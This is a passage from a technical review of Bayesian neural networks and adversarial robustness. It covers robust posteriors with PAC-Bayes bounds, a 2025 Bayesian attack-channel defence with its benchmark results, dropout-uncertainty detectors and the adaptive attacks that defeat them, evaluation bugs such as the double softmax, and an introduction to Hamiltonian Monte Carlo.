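For a linear prediction $\theta^\top x$ with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, no search for the worst input is necessary. The attacker moves $x$ a distance $\delta$ along $\theta$, in whichever direction increases the error, and the loss becomes

$$\ell_\delta(\theta, x, y) = \frac{\big(|y - \theta^\top x| + \delta\|\theta\|\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

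With an error of 0.5, $\|\theta\| = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

On each of seven regression datasets, with $\delta = 0.1$, the robust posterior had a lower worst-case loss than the ordinary posterior. The differences ranged from 0.002 to 0.036, on losses near 1. On clean data, the robust posterior's loss was slightly higher for five of the seven datasets.

The certificates are PAC-Bayesian bounds, which use the training data to limit the expected loss on new data, averaged over a distribution of models. When the test budget equals the training budget, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\beta$ and has the form

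$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_\delta}[R_\delta(\theta)] \le \frac{1}{n}\Big(A(X, Y) + \log\frac{1}{\beta}\Big) + \frac{c(d-1) + 1 + \sigma_x^2\|\theta^*\|^2/\sigma^2}{1-c}.$$

$A(X,Y)$ is a quantity computed from the $n$ training inputs and labels, $d$ is the number of features, $\sigma_x^2$ is the expected squared length of an input, and $\theta^*$ is the true parameter. The constant $c = 2\sigma_p^2(\sigma_x^2 + \delta^2)/\sigma^2$ must be below 1, which limits the prior variance $\sigma_p^2$. The bounds are valid but far from tight. The last term always exceeds 1 and does not shrink as data accumulate. It also depends on $\theta^*$, which is known only in simulations.

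The definition of a robust posterior does carry over to deep networks, and it is a more principled starting point than Adv-BNN's altered evidence lower bound. It also assumes a stronger attacker, who picks a new perturbation for each $\theta$, whereas Adv-BNN's attacker must use one perturbation for the whole distribution. A bound against the stronger attacker therefore also holds against the weaker one.

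The calculations do not carry over to deep networks, where the worst input has no closed form and PGD finds only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which cannot support a guarantee. Sabanayagam and colleagues also sampled the robust posterior of their small models with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which cannot be done for a large network.

They call their bounds the first rigorous PAC-Bayesian ones for adversarial robustness, but that is too broad, because *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had already reported non-vacuous bounds (tight enough to be informative) for weighted votes of classifiers. In *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Sun and Luo identify the main obstacle for deep networks: the standard limit on how far a change in the weights can move the output has to be extended to the adversarial setting. In *Non-vacuous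 Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues derive bounds for networks with random weights by combining PAC-Bayesian theory with randomised smoothing, which certifies predictions by averaging them over random noise.

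## Treating the attacker as a random process: a Bayesian defence of 2025

The robust posterior of Sabanayagam and colleagues assumes an attacker who always finds the worst input within the budget. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, instead give the attack a probability distribution too, because the defender does not know which attack will come. They derive two defences, one used when a possibly attacked input arrives and one used during training. Both did much better than adversarial training in the paper's experiments, but the adversarially trained network was unusually weak.

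The approach extends earlier work from the same group. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) objected that game-theoretic defences assume too much common knowledge between attacker and defender. They instead simulated the attacker's decisions, accounting for uncertainty about the attacker. That work covered only classifiers, while the 2025 framework also covers regression.

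### The attack channel

Arce and colleagues describe the attack by a channel $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$, the probability of the attacked input $x'$ given the clean input $x$ and the weights $\theta$. Because the channel depends on $\theta$, the attack can follow the network's gradients, as a white-box attacker would. A simple example takes one gradient step and adds Gaussian noise:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2} + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

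Without the gradient term, this is a plain noise channel. Another option is to run PGD from a random start with randomly drawn settings and add noise to the result. A mixture channel draws the type of attack, then the attacked input. For MNIST, the paper's main mixture, MIX, adds only noise to 40% of the images. The rest get one-step attacks with a budget of 1, split equally among three losses: cross-entropy, the Carlini–Wagner loss (based on the gap between the scores of the true class and its closest rival) and an entropy-based loss.

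The channel can also be a second neural network, a generator that takes an image and its label and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the change to each pixel. The generator and the classifier train alternately: the generator learns to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier learns to lower it on the generated images.

### Inferring the clean input

The reactive defence works at test time. It assumes that an attack changes the input but not the true label, which still depends on the clean $x$. The defender therefore has to infer $x$ from $x'$, and for a given network Bayes' rule gives

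$$p(x \mid x', \theta) \propto p(x' \mid x, \theta)\, p(x).$$

The distribution of clean images, $p(x)$, is hard to model, so Arce and colleagues replace it with the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$. With $S$ networks $\theta_s$ drawn from the posterior, the prediction becomes a weighted sum:

$$p(y \mid x', D) \approx \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s)\; p(y \mid x_i, \theta_s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(x' \mid x_k, \theta_s)}.$$

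The networks classify training images instead of $x'$ itself, and the images most likely to have turned into $x'$ get the most weight. Suppose the channel is Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$, and two training images lie at distances 2 and 3 from $x'$. Their weights are proportional to $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-4.5}$, which normalise to 92% and 8%.

This "online" formula also gives more influence to networks under which $x'$ is a likely result of an attack. A simpler "offline" version gives all networks equal influence.

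Both versions need $S \times N$ channel evaluations per prediction, and the defender must keep the training inputs in memory. Even with five networks and a random subset of 100 training inputs, the online version took 2,470 milliseconds per digit instead of 1.6. On regression data with few features, it took about five times as long as ordinary prediction. If the channel is an iterative attack, the defender can usually simulate it but not compute its density. Without the density, the defender cannot compute the weights and needs simulation-based inference.

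Randomised smoothing is a limiting case, which one obtains by fixing the weights, treating all clean inputs as equally likely and assuming Gaussian noise.

### Averaging over attacks during training

The proactive defence moves the work to training. It makes a different assumption about labels, namely that each training label depends on the attacked version of the image. The likelihood of a label is then an average over the channel, and the posterior uses this average in place of the usual likelihood:

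$$r_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_i, \theta)}\big[p(y_i \mid x', \theta)\big], \qquad p_R(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_i r_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Ordinary adversarial training follows in two steps. First, let the channel put all its probability on the worst input within the budget, $x_i^*(\theta)$, so that $r_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = p(y_i \mid x_i^*(\theta), \theta)$. Then take a flat prior and keep only the most probable weights:

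$$\arg\max_\theta \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i^*(\theta), \theta\big) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i).$$

Keeping the whole posterior instead of its peak gives the robust posterior of Sabanayagam and colleagues. Adv-BNN does not quite fit, because its attacker cannot respond to each $\theta$.

Arce and colleagues fit a variational posterior. Because the exact objective contains the logarithm of an average over attacks, which is awkward to estimate, they use the average of the logarithms instead. Suppose the true class has probability 0.9 under one attack and 0.1 under another. The exact objective gives a loss of 0.69, the substitute gives 1.20, and the worst case alone gives 2.30. The substitute is therefore closer to adversarial training than the exact objective is.

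The derivation also has a weak point, because the model has the label follow from the attack, but the attacks used in training depend on the label. If each label's likelihood assumes an attack against that label, the likelihoods need not add up to one. For example, if an attacker can push the probability of either class in a two-class network down to 0.3, the two likelihoods add up to 0.6. The result is then a generalised posterior, not an ordinary one, and Arce and colleagues describe their substitute objective in those terms.

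### Results on handwritten digits

The experiments used small variational networks with an independent Gaussian for each weight. The attacker had white-box access and an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0. PGD took 50 steps. The entropy attack perturbs inputs to raise the predictive entropy. PGD+, a two-stage attack from Feng and colleagues, takes 25 steps on the loss and 25 on the entropy.

The adversarial-training baseline used batches that were half clean images and half images attacked with a single gradient step. OS50 used the same mixture with Gaussian noise added, and NN50 took its attacked half from the learned generator. OS trained only on attacked images.

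The table gives accuracy and then negative log-likelihood, which for a classifier is the average cross-entropy on the test images. A lower negative log-likelihood is better, and giving all ten digits equal probability would score 2.30.

| MNIST | Clean | PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% / 0.12 | 6% / 16.33 | 53% / 3.02 | 89% / 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 87% / 2.82 | 14% / 14.90 | 60% / 5.54 | 79% / 3.24 |
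| OS | 84% / 2.90 | 58% / 5.62 | 73% / 3.91 | 83% / 3.09 |
| OS50 | 96% / 0.37 | 67% / 3.56 | 84% / 1.65 | 93% / 0.81 |
| MIX | 97% / 0.22 | 70% / 2.88 | 87% / 0.91 | 94% / 0.43 |
| NN50 | 96% / 0.38 | 60% / 4.64 | 83% / 1.89 | 93% / 0.81 |
| Reactive, online | 89% / 3.46 | 81% / 4.10 | 84% / 3.68 | 88% / 3.38 |
| Reactive, offline | 87% / 10.18 | 77% / 10.71 | 85% / 10.28 | 86% / 9.69 |

MIX has the best overall balance, but its probabilities are poor under PGD. It classifies 70% of the digits correctly, yet its negative log-likelihood of 2.88 is worse than that of uniform guessing. If the correct answers contribute little to that figure, MIX typically gave the true class a probability of around 1 in 10,000 on the digits it got wrong.

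The reactive defences kept the most accuracy under PGD but lost clean accuracy. Arce and colleagues attribute that loss to oversmoothing. The small training subsets probably contribute too, since 100 images include only about ten examples of each digit. When one training image has nearly all the weight, a small change to $x'$ hardly alters the prediction. This may cause gradient masking, so the robustness figures should be treated with some caution.

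Adversarial training had lower accuracy and a worse negative log-likelihood than the undefended network on clean images and under the entropy attack. Under PGD+, it had higher accuracy but still a worse negative log-likelihood.

Another test measured selective prediction on an equal mix of MNIST digits and FashionMNIST images, which show clothes and so have no correct digit label. The attacker used PGD+ on the digits to cause errors and raise their entropy. It also lowered the entropy of the clothing images so that they would pass as digits. The system then discarded the more uncertain half of the images. MIX and NN50 were more accurate on the remaining half than the reactive defences at every attack strength.

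### Results on regression

In regression, the attacker tries to shift a numerical prediction. Models predict a wine's quality score from chemical measurements in the Wine dataset, and a building's energy load in Energy Efficiency. The table gives root-mean-square error and then negative log-likelihood, again with a budget of 2.0. PGD+ did the most damage to the undefended network on both datasets.

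| | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD+ | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.75 / 1.16 | 22.47 / 316.88 | 2.32 / 0.64 | 9.73 / 221.56 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 / 1.15 | 8.60 / 30.91 | 2.41 / 1.33 | 8.59 / 23.19 |
| MIX | 0.74 / 1.12 | 1.53 / 2.56 | 2.27 / 1.50 | 4.69 / 6.78 |
| NN50 | 0.79 / 1.22 | 0.96 / 1.40 | 2.25 / 1.75 | 5.91 / 5.59 |
| Reactive, online | 1.11 / 1.25 | 1.08 / 1.42 | 2.96 / 6.09 | 3.17 / 7.97 |

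The improvement over the undefended network is very large, but on Wine it is less impressive when compared with a constant prediction. Always predicting the average quality score gives an error of about 0.9 (or 1.0 if the scores are standardised), and no attacker can change that prediction. The online reactive defence has a higher error than this even on clean data, and NN50 under PGD+ only roughly matches it.

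On a third dataset, California Housing, adversarial training was worse than no defence under every attack. Under PGD, its error was 1.69, compared with 0.43 for the undefended network. MIX also had a higher error than the undefended network under three of the four attacks (0.52 under PGD), although its negative log-likelihood was lower under all four.

### A weak baseline

Arce and colleagues attribute the gap between OS50 and adversarial training on MNIST (67% against 14% under PGD) to the randomness of the channel. But adversarial training has done much better elsewhere. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), a deterministic network trained on $\ell_2$ PGD scored 99.2% on clean digits and kept 69.2% accuracy at the same budget of 2.0 against a broad set of $\ell_2$ attacks, most with ten restarts. The comparison is not exact because this network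 was larger, but the network roughly matches MIX without any distribution over attacks or weights.

The noise may have given OS50 its advantage simply by making training more stable. Networks trained on one-step attacks can suddenly lose their robustness to multi-step ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found in *Make Some Noise* that adding strong noise around the clean image, without clipping the result to the budget, is highly effective at preventing this. OS50 also adds unclipped noise, though it does so after the gradient step.

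The June 2026 revision adds a baseline trained on multi-step PGD, which reaches only 15% under PGD at 2.0. Arce and colleagues conclude that the one-step baseline did not distort their findings. Since the 2019 network reached 69.2%, it seems more likely that something else in the training set-up weakened the baseline.

The revision also gives reason to doubt small differences between the variants. In a separate test of the training objective, MIX averaged 67% under attack, with a standard deviation of 27 points. The main comparison reports only 2 points for MIX, but over three test sets. If the larger figure reflects differences between training runs, a gap of a few points between MIX and OS50 means little. Averaging 50 attack samples per image during training raised the average from 67% to 83%, so noisy gradients were probably a large part of the problem.

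To show that the method works beyond small datasets, the revision adds CIFAR-10 tests at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0. Under PGD, MIX scores 79%, adversarial training 73% and the undefended network 44%. The last two scores are far higher than the earlier results published with MadryLab's *robustness*, a software library for training and attacking networks. There, an adversarially trained network scores about 18% at this budget and an undefended one scores 0%. Even at a budget of 0.25, the undefended network scores below 9%. Either the revision measures its budget on a different pixel scale or its attack is weak, so the 79% is not evidence of robustness at a budget of 2.0 on the usual scale.

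### Attacks outside the channel

Arce and colleagues argue that training on a distribution of attacks can protect against kinds of attack outside that distribution. NN50 is their best evidence. They trained it only on clean images and the generator's output, yet it kept 60% accuracy under PGD, compared with 6% for the undefended network. MIX was also fairly robust to 50-step attacks with a budget of 2, although they trained it only on one-step attacks with a budget of 1.

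These are modest extensions, however. PGD and PGD+ have the same aims as the attacks in MIX, with more steps and a larger budget, and every test attack uses the $\ell_2$ norm. Changing the norm is a harder test. The 2019 network that kept 69.2% under $\ell_2$ attacks kept 0.4% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.3. (That budget allows an $\ell_2$ length of up to 8.4 on MNIST, so the attack was also much larger.) Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, likewise found that existing defences on ImageNet provided little robustness to attacks not used in training. None of these defences used a random channel, but the 2025 experiments give no evidence that one would do better against a new norm.

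*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) proves a bound on generalisation to new attacks that depends on how much a network's features vary across the attacks used in training. The bound gives some support to training on varied attacks, but the benefit depends on what the network learns, so randomness alone does not guarantee it.

Even attacks inside the channel can cause high loss, because the defender averages over them while the attacker can choose the worst one every time. Suppose the channel gives 1% probability to an attack that reduces the true class's probability to 0.0001, and under all other attacks that probability stays at 0.99. The loss is 0.02 under the exact proactive objective and 0.10 under the substitute, but 9.2 if an attacker always uses the rare attack. The channel adapts to the weights through the gradients, but in MIX the proportions of the attack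 types are fixed in advance.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* compared averaging with worst-case training, using $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. When the attacker could choose the most damaging of the three for each image, training on all three with equal weight gave 34.9% accuracy on MNIST. A method that picks the most damaging norm at every gradient step of the training attack gave 58.4%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 40.6% and 47.0%, respectively.

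An attacker can also combine attacks. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that combining $\ell_\infty$ noise with a small spatial change, such as a rotation, can be stronger than either alone. A mixture channel that draws one type of attack per image never produces such a combination, so the defender would have to anticipate it and add it as a separate component.

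## Dropout sampling as a detector of adversarial examples

Adv-BNN and the 2025 framework are designed to classify attacked images correctly. A detector only has to flag those images; the network may still mislabel them. Dropout sampling is the easiest uncertainty-based detector to build, because many networks are already trained with dropout and need no further training. Three papers from 2017 and 2018 reported encouraging results, but none gives good reason to expect the detector to work against an attacker who prepares for it.

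### Many networks from one set of weights

Training with dropout keeps a network from relying too much on any one unit. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at test time, often switching off each unit with probability 0.5, so the weights of layer $l$ in a given pass are

$$W_l = M_l\,\mathrm{diag}(z_l), \qquad z_{l,j} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_l).$$

Here $M_l$ is the layer's trained weight matrix, and $p_l$ is the probability of keeping a unit. When $z_{l,j} = 0$, all the weights leading out of unit $j$ are set to zero.

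In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed that training with dropout amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model built from layers of random functions. Each pass with dropout is then a draw from an approximate posterior.

Their derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer, but detectors often use it only near the output. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), for example, inserts a single dropout layer before the final classifier and uses 20 passes as a baseline for spotting unfamiliar images. The sampled networks then share every earlier layer. If an attack makes a cat's features look like a dog's in those layers, every sampled network receives the dog-like features.

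Given the class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ from $T$ passes, one can compute the total uncertainty or the epistemic uncertainty as defined earlier. A simpler score is the variance of the probabilities, summed over the classes:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|p_t\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big\|^2 .$$

The variance is zero when all passes agree. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, showed that this variance is the leading term in a series expansion of the epistemic uncertainty. For two networks that output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the variance is 0.32 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.37. The match is much worse for confident networks. If they output (0.02, 0.98) and (0.04, 0.96), the variance is 0.0002 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.0017.

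The detector flags an image if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

### The first detector and its break

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, computed the variance from 50 passes. They used a logistic regression, trained on attacked images, to combine it with a density score, which measures how close an image's features in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the predicted label. The resulting detector had an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The unattacked images included some with random noise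 of the same size as the attacks, so the detector was not just detecting noise.

The CIFAR-10 results for each attack show a weakness in the uncertainty score. The basic iterative method (BIM) is essentially PGD without the random start, and JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Images whose uncertainty rose | AUC of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 0.722 |
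| BIM, stopped at the first wrong label | 83.4% | 0.811 |
| BIM, continued well past it | 4.0% | 0.954 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 0.915 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.9% | 0.922 |

When BIM continued after the label had changed, the sampled networks were less uncertain about the attacked image than about the original 96% of the time. The attack was not designed to lower uncertainty, but it pushed the image further into the wrong class, where the networks agreed. The combined detector still worked because the density score fell for 98.8% of these images.

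Feinman and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017) did so for ten detectors, including this one, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but not the resulting parameters.

Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$, instead of working within a fixed budget:

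$$\min_{x'}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

$Z$ denotes the network's scores before the softmax, and $\kappa$ sets the margin by which the target class's score must exceed all others. When these attacks were not adapted to the detector, the dropout score detected 75% of them on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

In their first adaptive attempt, Carlini and Wagner treated "detected" as an extra class whose score rose with $U$. The detector still caught 60% of the images because no value of $c$ balanced the terms, since $U$ depends on probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude.

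They then dropped $U$ from the objective. They drew $K$ dropout networks and added up their losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

If every sampled network confidently predicts $t$, the variance is also small. Adding up the networks' losses suits this purpose, although it can be a weak way to attack an averaged prediction. Each network's loss stops falling once $t$ leads by $\kappa$, so the attack concentrates on the networks where $t$ does not yet have that lead.

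This attack evaded the detector 98% of the time, though it needed larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average $\ell_2$ distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, large enough that a person might begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, and stayed imperceptible. For comparison, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows an $\ell_2$ distortion of up to 1.74.

On MNIST, an attacker who did not know the exact parameters but trained a substitute network on different data still succeeded 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner interpret this partly in the defence's favour, because dropout forces even a white-box attacker to find a perturbation that works on networks the attacker has not seen, which is about as hard as a transfer attack. They called dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken", and randomisation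 the most promising direction for future work.

They broke the density score separately. They did not need an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the attacked images had a higher density than the originals. They did not report an attack on the logistic regression that combines the two scores, but neither score is reliable on its own.

### A one-step attack on handwritten digits

*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) compared Monte Carlo dropout with three other Bayesian networks on MNIST. Rawat and colleagues measured total uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty and the variation ratio, the share of forward passes whose label differs from the most common one. All three measures rose under attack in all four networks, much as they did under random noise. They concluded that Bayesian networks could be considered for detecting adversarial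 examples.

They took some care over the attack, computing the gradient from the loss of the averaged prediction, but they used only FGSM, which takes a single step. Feinman and colleagues' MNIST results suggest how much this matters, since uncertainty rose for 92.2% of images under FGSM but for only 60.7% under the longer version of BIM. A rise in uncertainty under FGSM is therefore poor evidence of what happens under a multi-step attack.

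### Cats, dogs and epistemic uncertainty

Smith and Gal asked which kind of uncertainty a detector should use. A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high total uncertainty even when it isn't adversarial, so a detector based on total uncertainty would wrongly flag it. Epistemic uncertainty should stay low on such an image if the network has seen similar ones, and rise only on images unlike the training data.

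An experiment that blended pairs of MNIST digits illustrates this. Blending the pixels gives images that look like no real digit, and both total and epistemic uncertainty rose on these. Blending the digits inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, gives plausible but ambiguous digits. Total uncertainty rose on these too, but epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant.

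Their main experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with dropout and a new classifier, and ran 20 passes per image. The unattacked set contained clean and noisy photographs. The table gives results for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 5, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. MIM is BIM with momentum.

| Attack | AUC, total uncertainty | AUC, epistemic uncertainty | Attack success, dropout on | Attack success, dropout off |
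|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90.0% | 75.7% |
| FGSM | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56.3% | 51.7% |
| MIM | 0.048 | 0.657 | 91.7% | 74.3% |

An AUC of 0.071 is far worse than guessing, because the attacked images nearly always had lower total uncertainty than the unattacked ones. Smith and Gal noted that this happens when an attack makes one wrong class very probable, and that it also limits their preferred signal.

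They did not claim dropout was a convincing defence. Their maps of the autoencoder's space showed "holes" where the network was confident about meaningless images, and they suggested combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points. They said dropout networks were harder to attack than deterministic ones, but in their own table the attacks succeeded more often with dropout on, at both budgets they tried.

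### Three errors in the experiment

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found that the advantage of epistemic uncertainty came from mistakes in the evaluation.

One error concerned batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's features using a mean and a variance. During training these come from the current batch, but at test time the network should use fixed values stored from training. The code left the layers in training mode and processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches. Each image's score therefore depended on the other images in its batch, and the detector could use the batch statistics to tell the groups apart.

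The code also mistakenly clipped the noisy photographs' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although they ran up to 255. This destroyed most of the information and made the images nearly alike, so the model's epistemic uncertainty on them was very low. The evaluation counted it as correct when the detector accepted these images.

This could be enough to explain the reported AUC of 0.728. Suppose that half of the unattacked images were noisy and scored below every attacked image, while the scores of clean and attacked images were indistinguishable. The AUC would then be $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

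The remaining error was the double softmax that also affected the spectral-norm penalty code. After correcting all three errors, Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. If detection works, this accuracy should rise as they reject more images. Instead it stayed flat or fell, so detection was no better than chance and sometimes worse. Epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

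The gradients shrank during a 40-step PGD attack, so they also built a stronger attack. It first attacks the network with dropout off, then takes 40 more steps to lower the uncertainty, averaging over 10 dropout samples at each step. With a budget of 10/255, it reduced accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector. Feng and colleagues ran new tests on their own dropout networks and also found that detection failed.

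### What a second softmax does to the loss

The double softmax is an easy mistake to make with Bayesian networks. Standard attack libraries expect a network's raw scores and apply the softmax inside the loss. A Bayesian network has to average probabilities, so its softmax comes before the averaging, and the library then applies another one to the result:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{p_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{p_j}} \;\le\; \frac{e}{e + K - 1}.$$

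Since each $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, its exponential lies between 1 and 2.718, so the new probabilities cannot differ by much. The largest possible probability is 0.731 with two classes and 0.232 with ten.

The correct cross-entropy is zero when the true class has probability 1, and it has no upper limit. Applying softmax a second time restricts the loss to between 0.31 and 1.31 with two classes, and between 1.46 and 2.46 with ten. If an attack on a two-class network lowers the true class's probability from 0.999 to 0.001, the correct loss rises from 0.001 to 6.9, but the loss computed with the second softmax rises only from 0.31 to 1.31.

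How much this weakens an attack depends partly on the number of classes. With two classes, both losses rise whenever the true class's probability falls, so their gradients point the same way. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient therefore takes the same steps, unless the gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent. For this reason, the mistakes with the batches and the noisy images probably did more to inflate the cats-and-dogs result. With ten classes, the second softmax also makes the loss depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes, which can change the direction of the attack. Taking the logarithm of the averaged probability directly fixes the problem.

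### A detector from 2026

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, combine several detection methods and take the uncertainty from a single network instead of dropout samples. One component learns to sort images into clean ones and five types of attack. Another makes ten randomly altered copies of the image, using flips, blur, compression and similar changes, and computes five measures of how unstable the predictions and features are. A small classifier turns these measures into an amount of evidence $e_i \ge 0$ for each of the $K = 6$ categories, and the uncertainty is

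$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}(e_i + 1)} .$$

With no evidence at all, $u = 1$. With a total evidence of 54, it falls to 0.1.

On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the AUC was 0.961 for FGSM, 0.942 for PGD and 0.883 for geometric changes such as rotation. It was 0.865 for PGD combined with rotation and scaling, which was not in the system's training data.

Boughdiri and colleagues assume a white-box attacker with complete access to the target model, but their reported attacks are designed only to change the image classifier's label. None is designed to lower $u$, keep the predictions stable across the altered copies, or fool the component that recognises attack types. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, the tested attacker is unaware of the detector. The paper mentions adaptive attacks as a remaining risk but does not test any.

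An attacker could adapt to AEGIS using existing techniques, by averaging gradients over the random alterations and adding the uncertainty to the objective. The number of changed labels has no useful gradient, but the attacker could use the class probabilities instead. Until someone tries this, the AUC figures measure only how well AEGIS detects attacks that were not designed to evade it.

### Detecting attackers who are not hiding

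Detecting non-adaptive attacks is still useful. It can catch people who run standard attack tools or reuse images made for another model, and it gives an operator a reason to send an image for human review. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports a clean image with an uncertainty of 0.222. Under FGSM, the network misclassified the image, but its uncertainty rose to 0.278 at the smallest budget and 0.555 at the largest. Such a warning is worth having where a wrong answer is dangerous, even though a determined attacker could suppress it.

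Smaller perturbations are harder to detect. *USAD* (2026), another uncertainty-based detector, caught 20% of BIM attacks at the smallest perturbation budget and all of them at six times that budget.

False alarms further limit the practical value of detection. The component of AEGIS that recognises attack types catches 89.6% of attacked images and wrongly rejects 3.8% of clean ones. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, it raises on average about 38 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones per 1,000 images. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend reporting the share of attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of natural images.

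There is also a theoretical reason to distrust claims of much more than this. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) shows how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier with half the perturbation budget. The classifier takes an image that may have been perturbed by up to $\varepsilon/2$, searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds if the detector accepts the clean original. Any image it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so a detector that is reliable up to $\varepsilon$ guarantees the correct label. The search is far too slow to use, so the argument does not rule out good detectors. But a detector that worked on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, far above the best result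 on RobustBench.

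## Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posteriors and the vanishing-gradient argument

Dropout only crudely approximates the posterior, so its failure as a detector does not settle whether the exact posterior would resist attack. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that it would, at least in the idealised limit of very wide networks trained on abundant data, where the gradients that an attacker follows should cancel out when averaged over the posterior. Their experiments included networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and they reported 97.0% robust accuracy on MNIST. When Feng and colleagues corrected the attack code and used a stronger attack, robust accuracy fell to 2.19%.

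### Drawing networks from the posterior

HMC borrows its method from mechanics. It treats a network's weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w).$$

Networks that fit the data well and are probable under the prior lie in the valleys. To get from one network to the next, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. Give the ball a random push, by drawing a momentum $r$ with one standard Gaussian value per weight.
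2. Follow the ball's motion for a fixed number of small time steps. The gradient of $U$ changes the momentum, and the momentum changes the weights.
3. Compute the total energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac12\|r\|^2$ at the start and the end. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, and otherwise keep the old ones.

Exact motion would conserve the total energy, and the algorithm would accept every move. The acceptance step corrects for the error from the finite time steps. If the energy rises by 0.1, the algorithm accepts the move about 90% of the time, and if it rises by 3, only about 5% of the time. The intractable evidence $p(D)$ would only add a constant to $U$, so it drops out.

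A long enough HMC chain visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability, whatever the shape of the posterior. Researchers therefore use HMC as the reference for judging approximations that need less computation.

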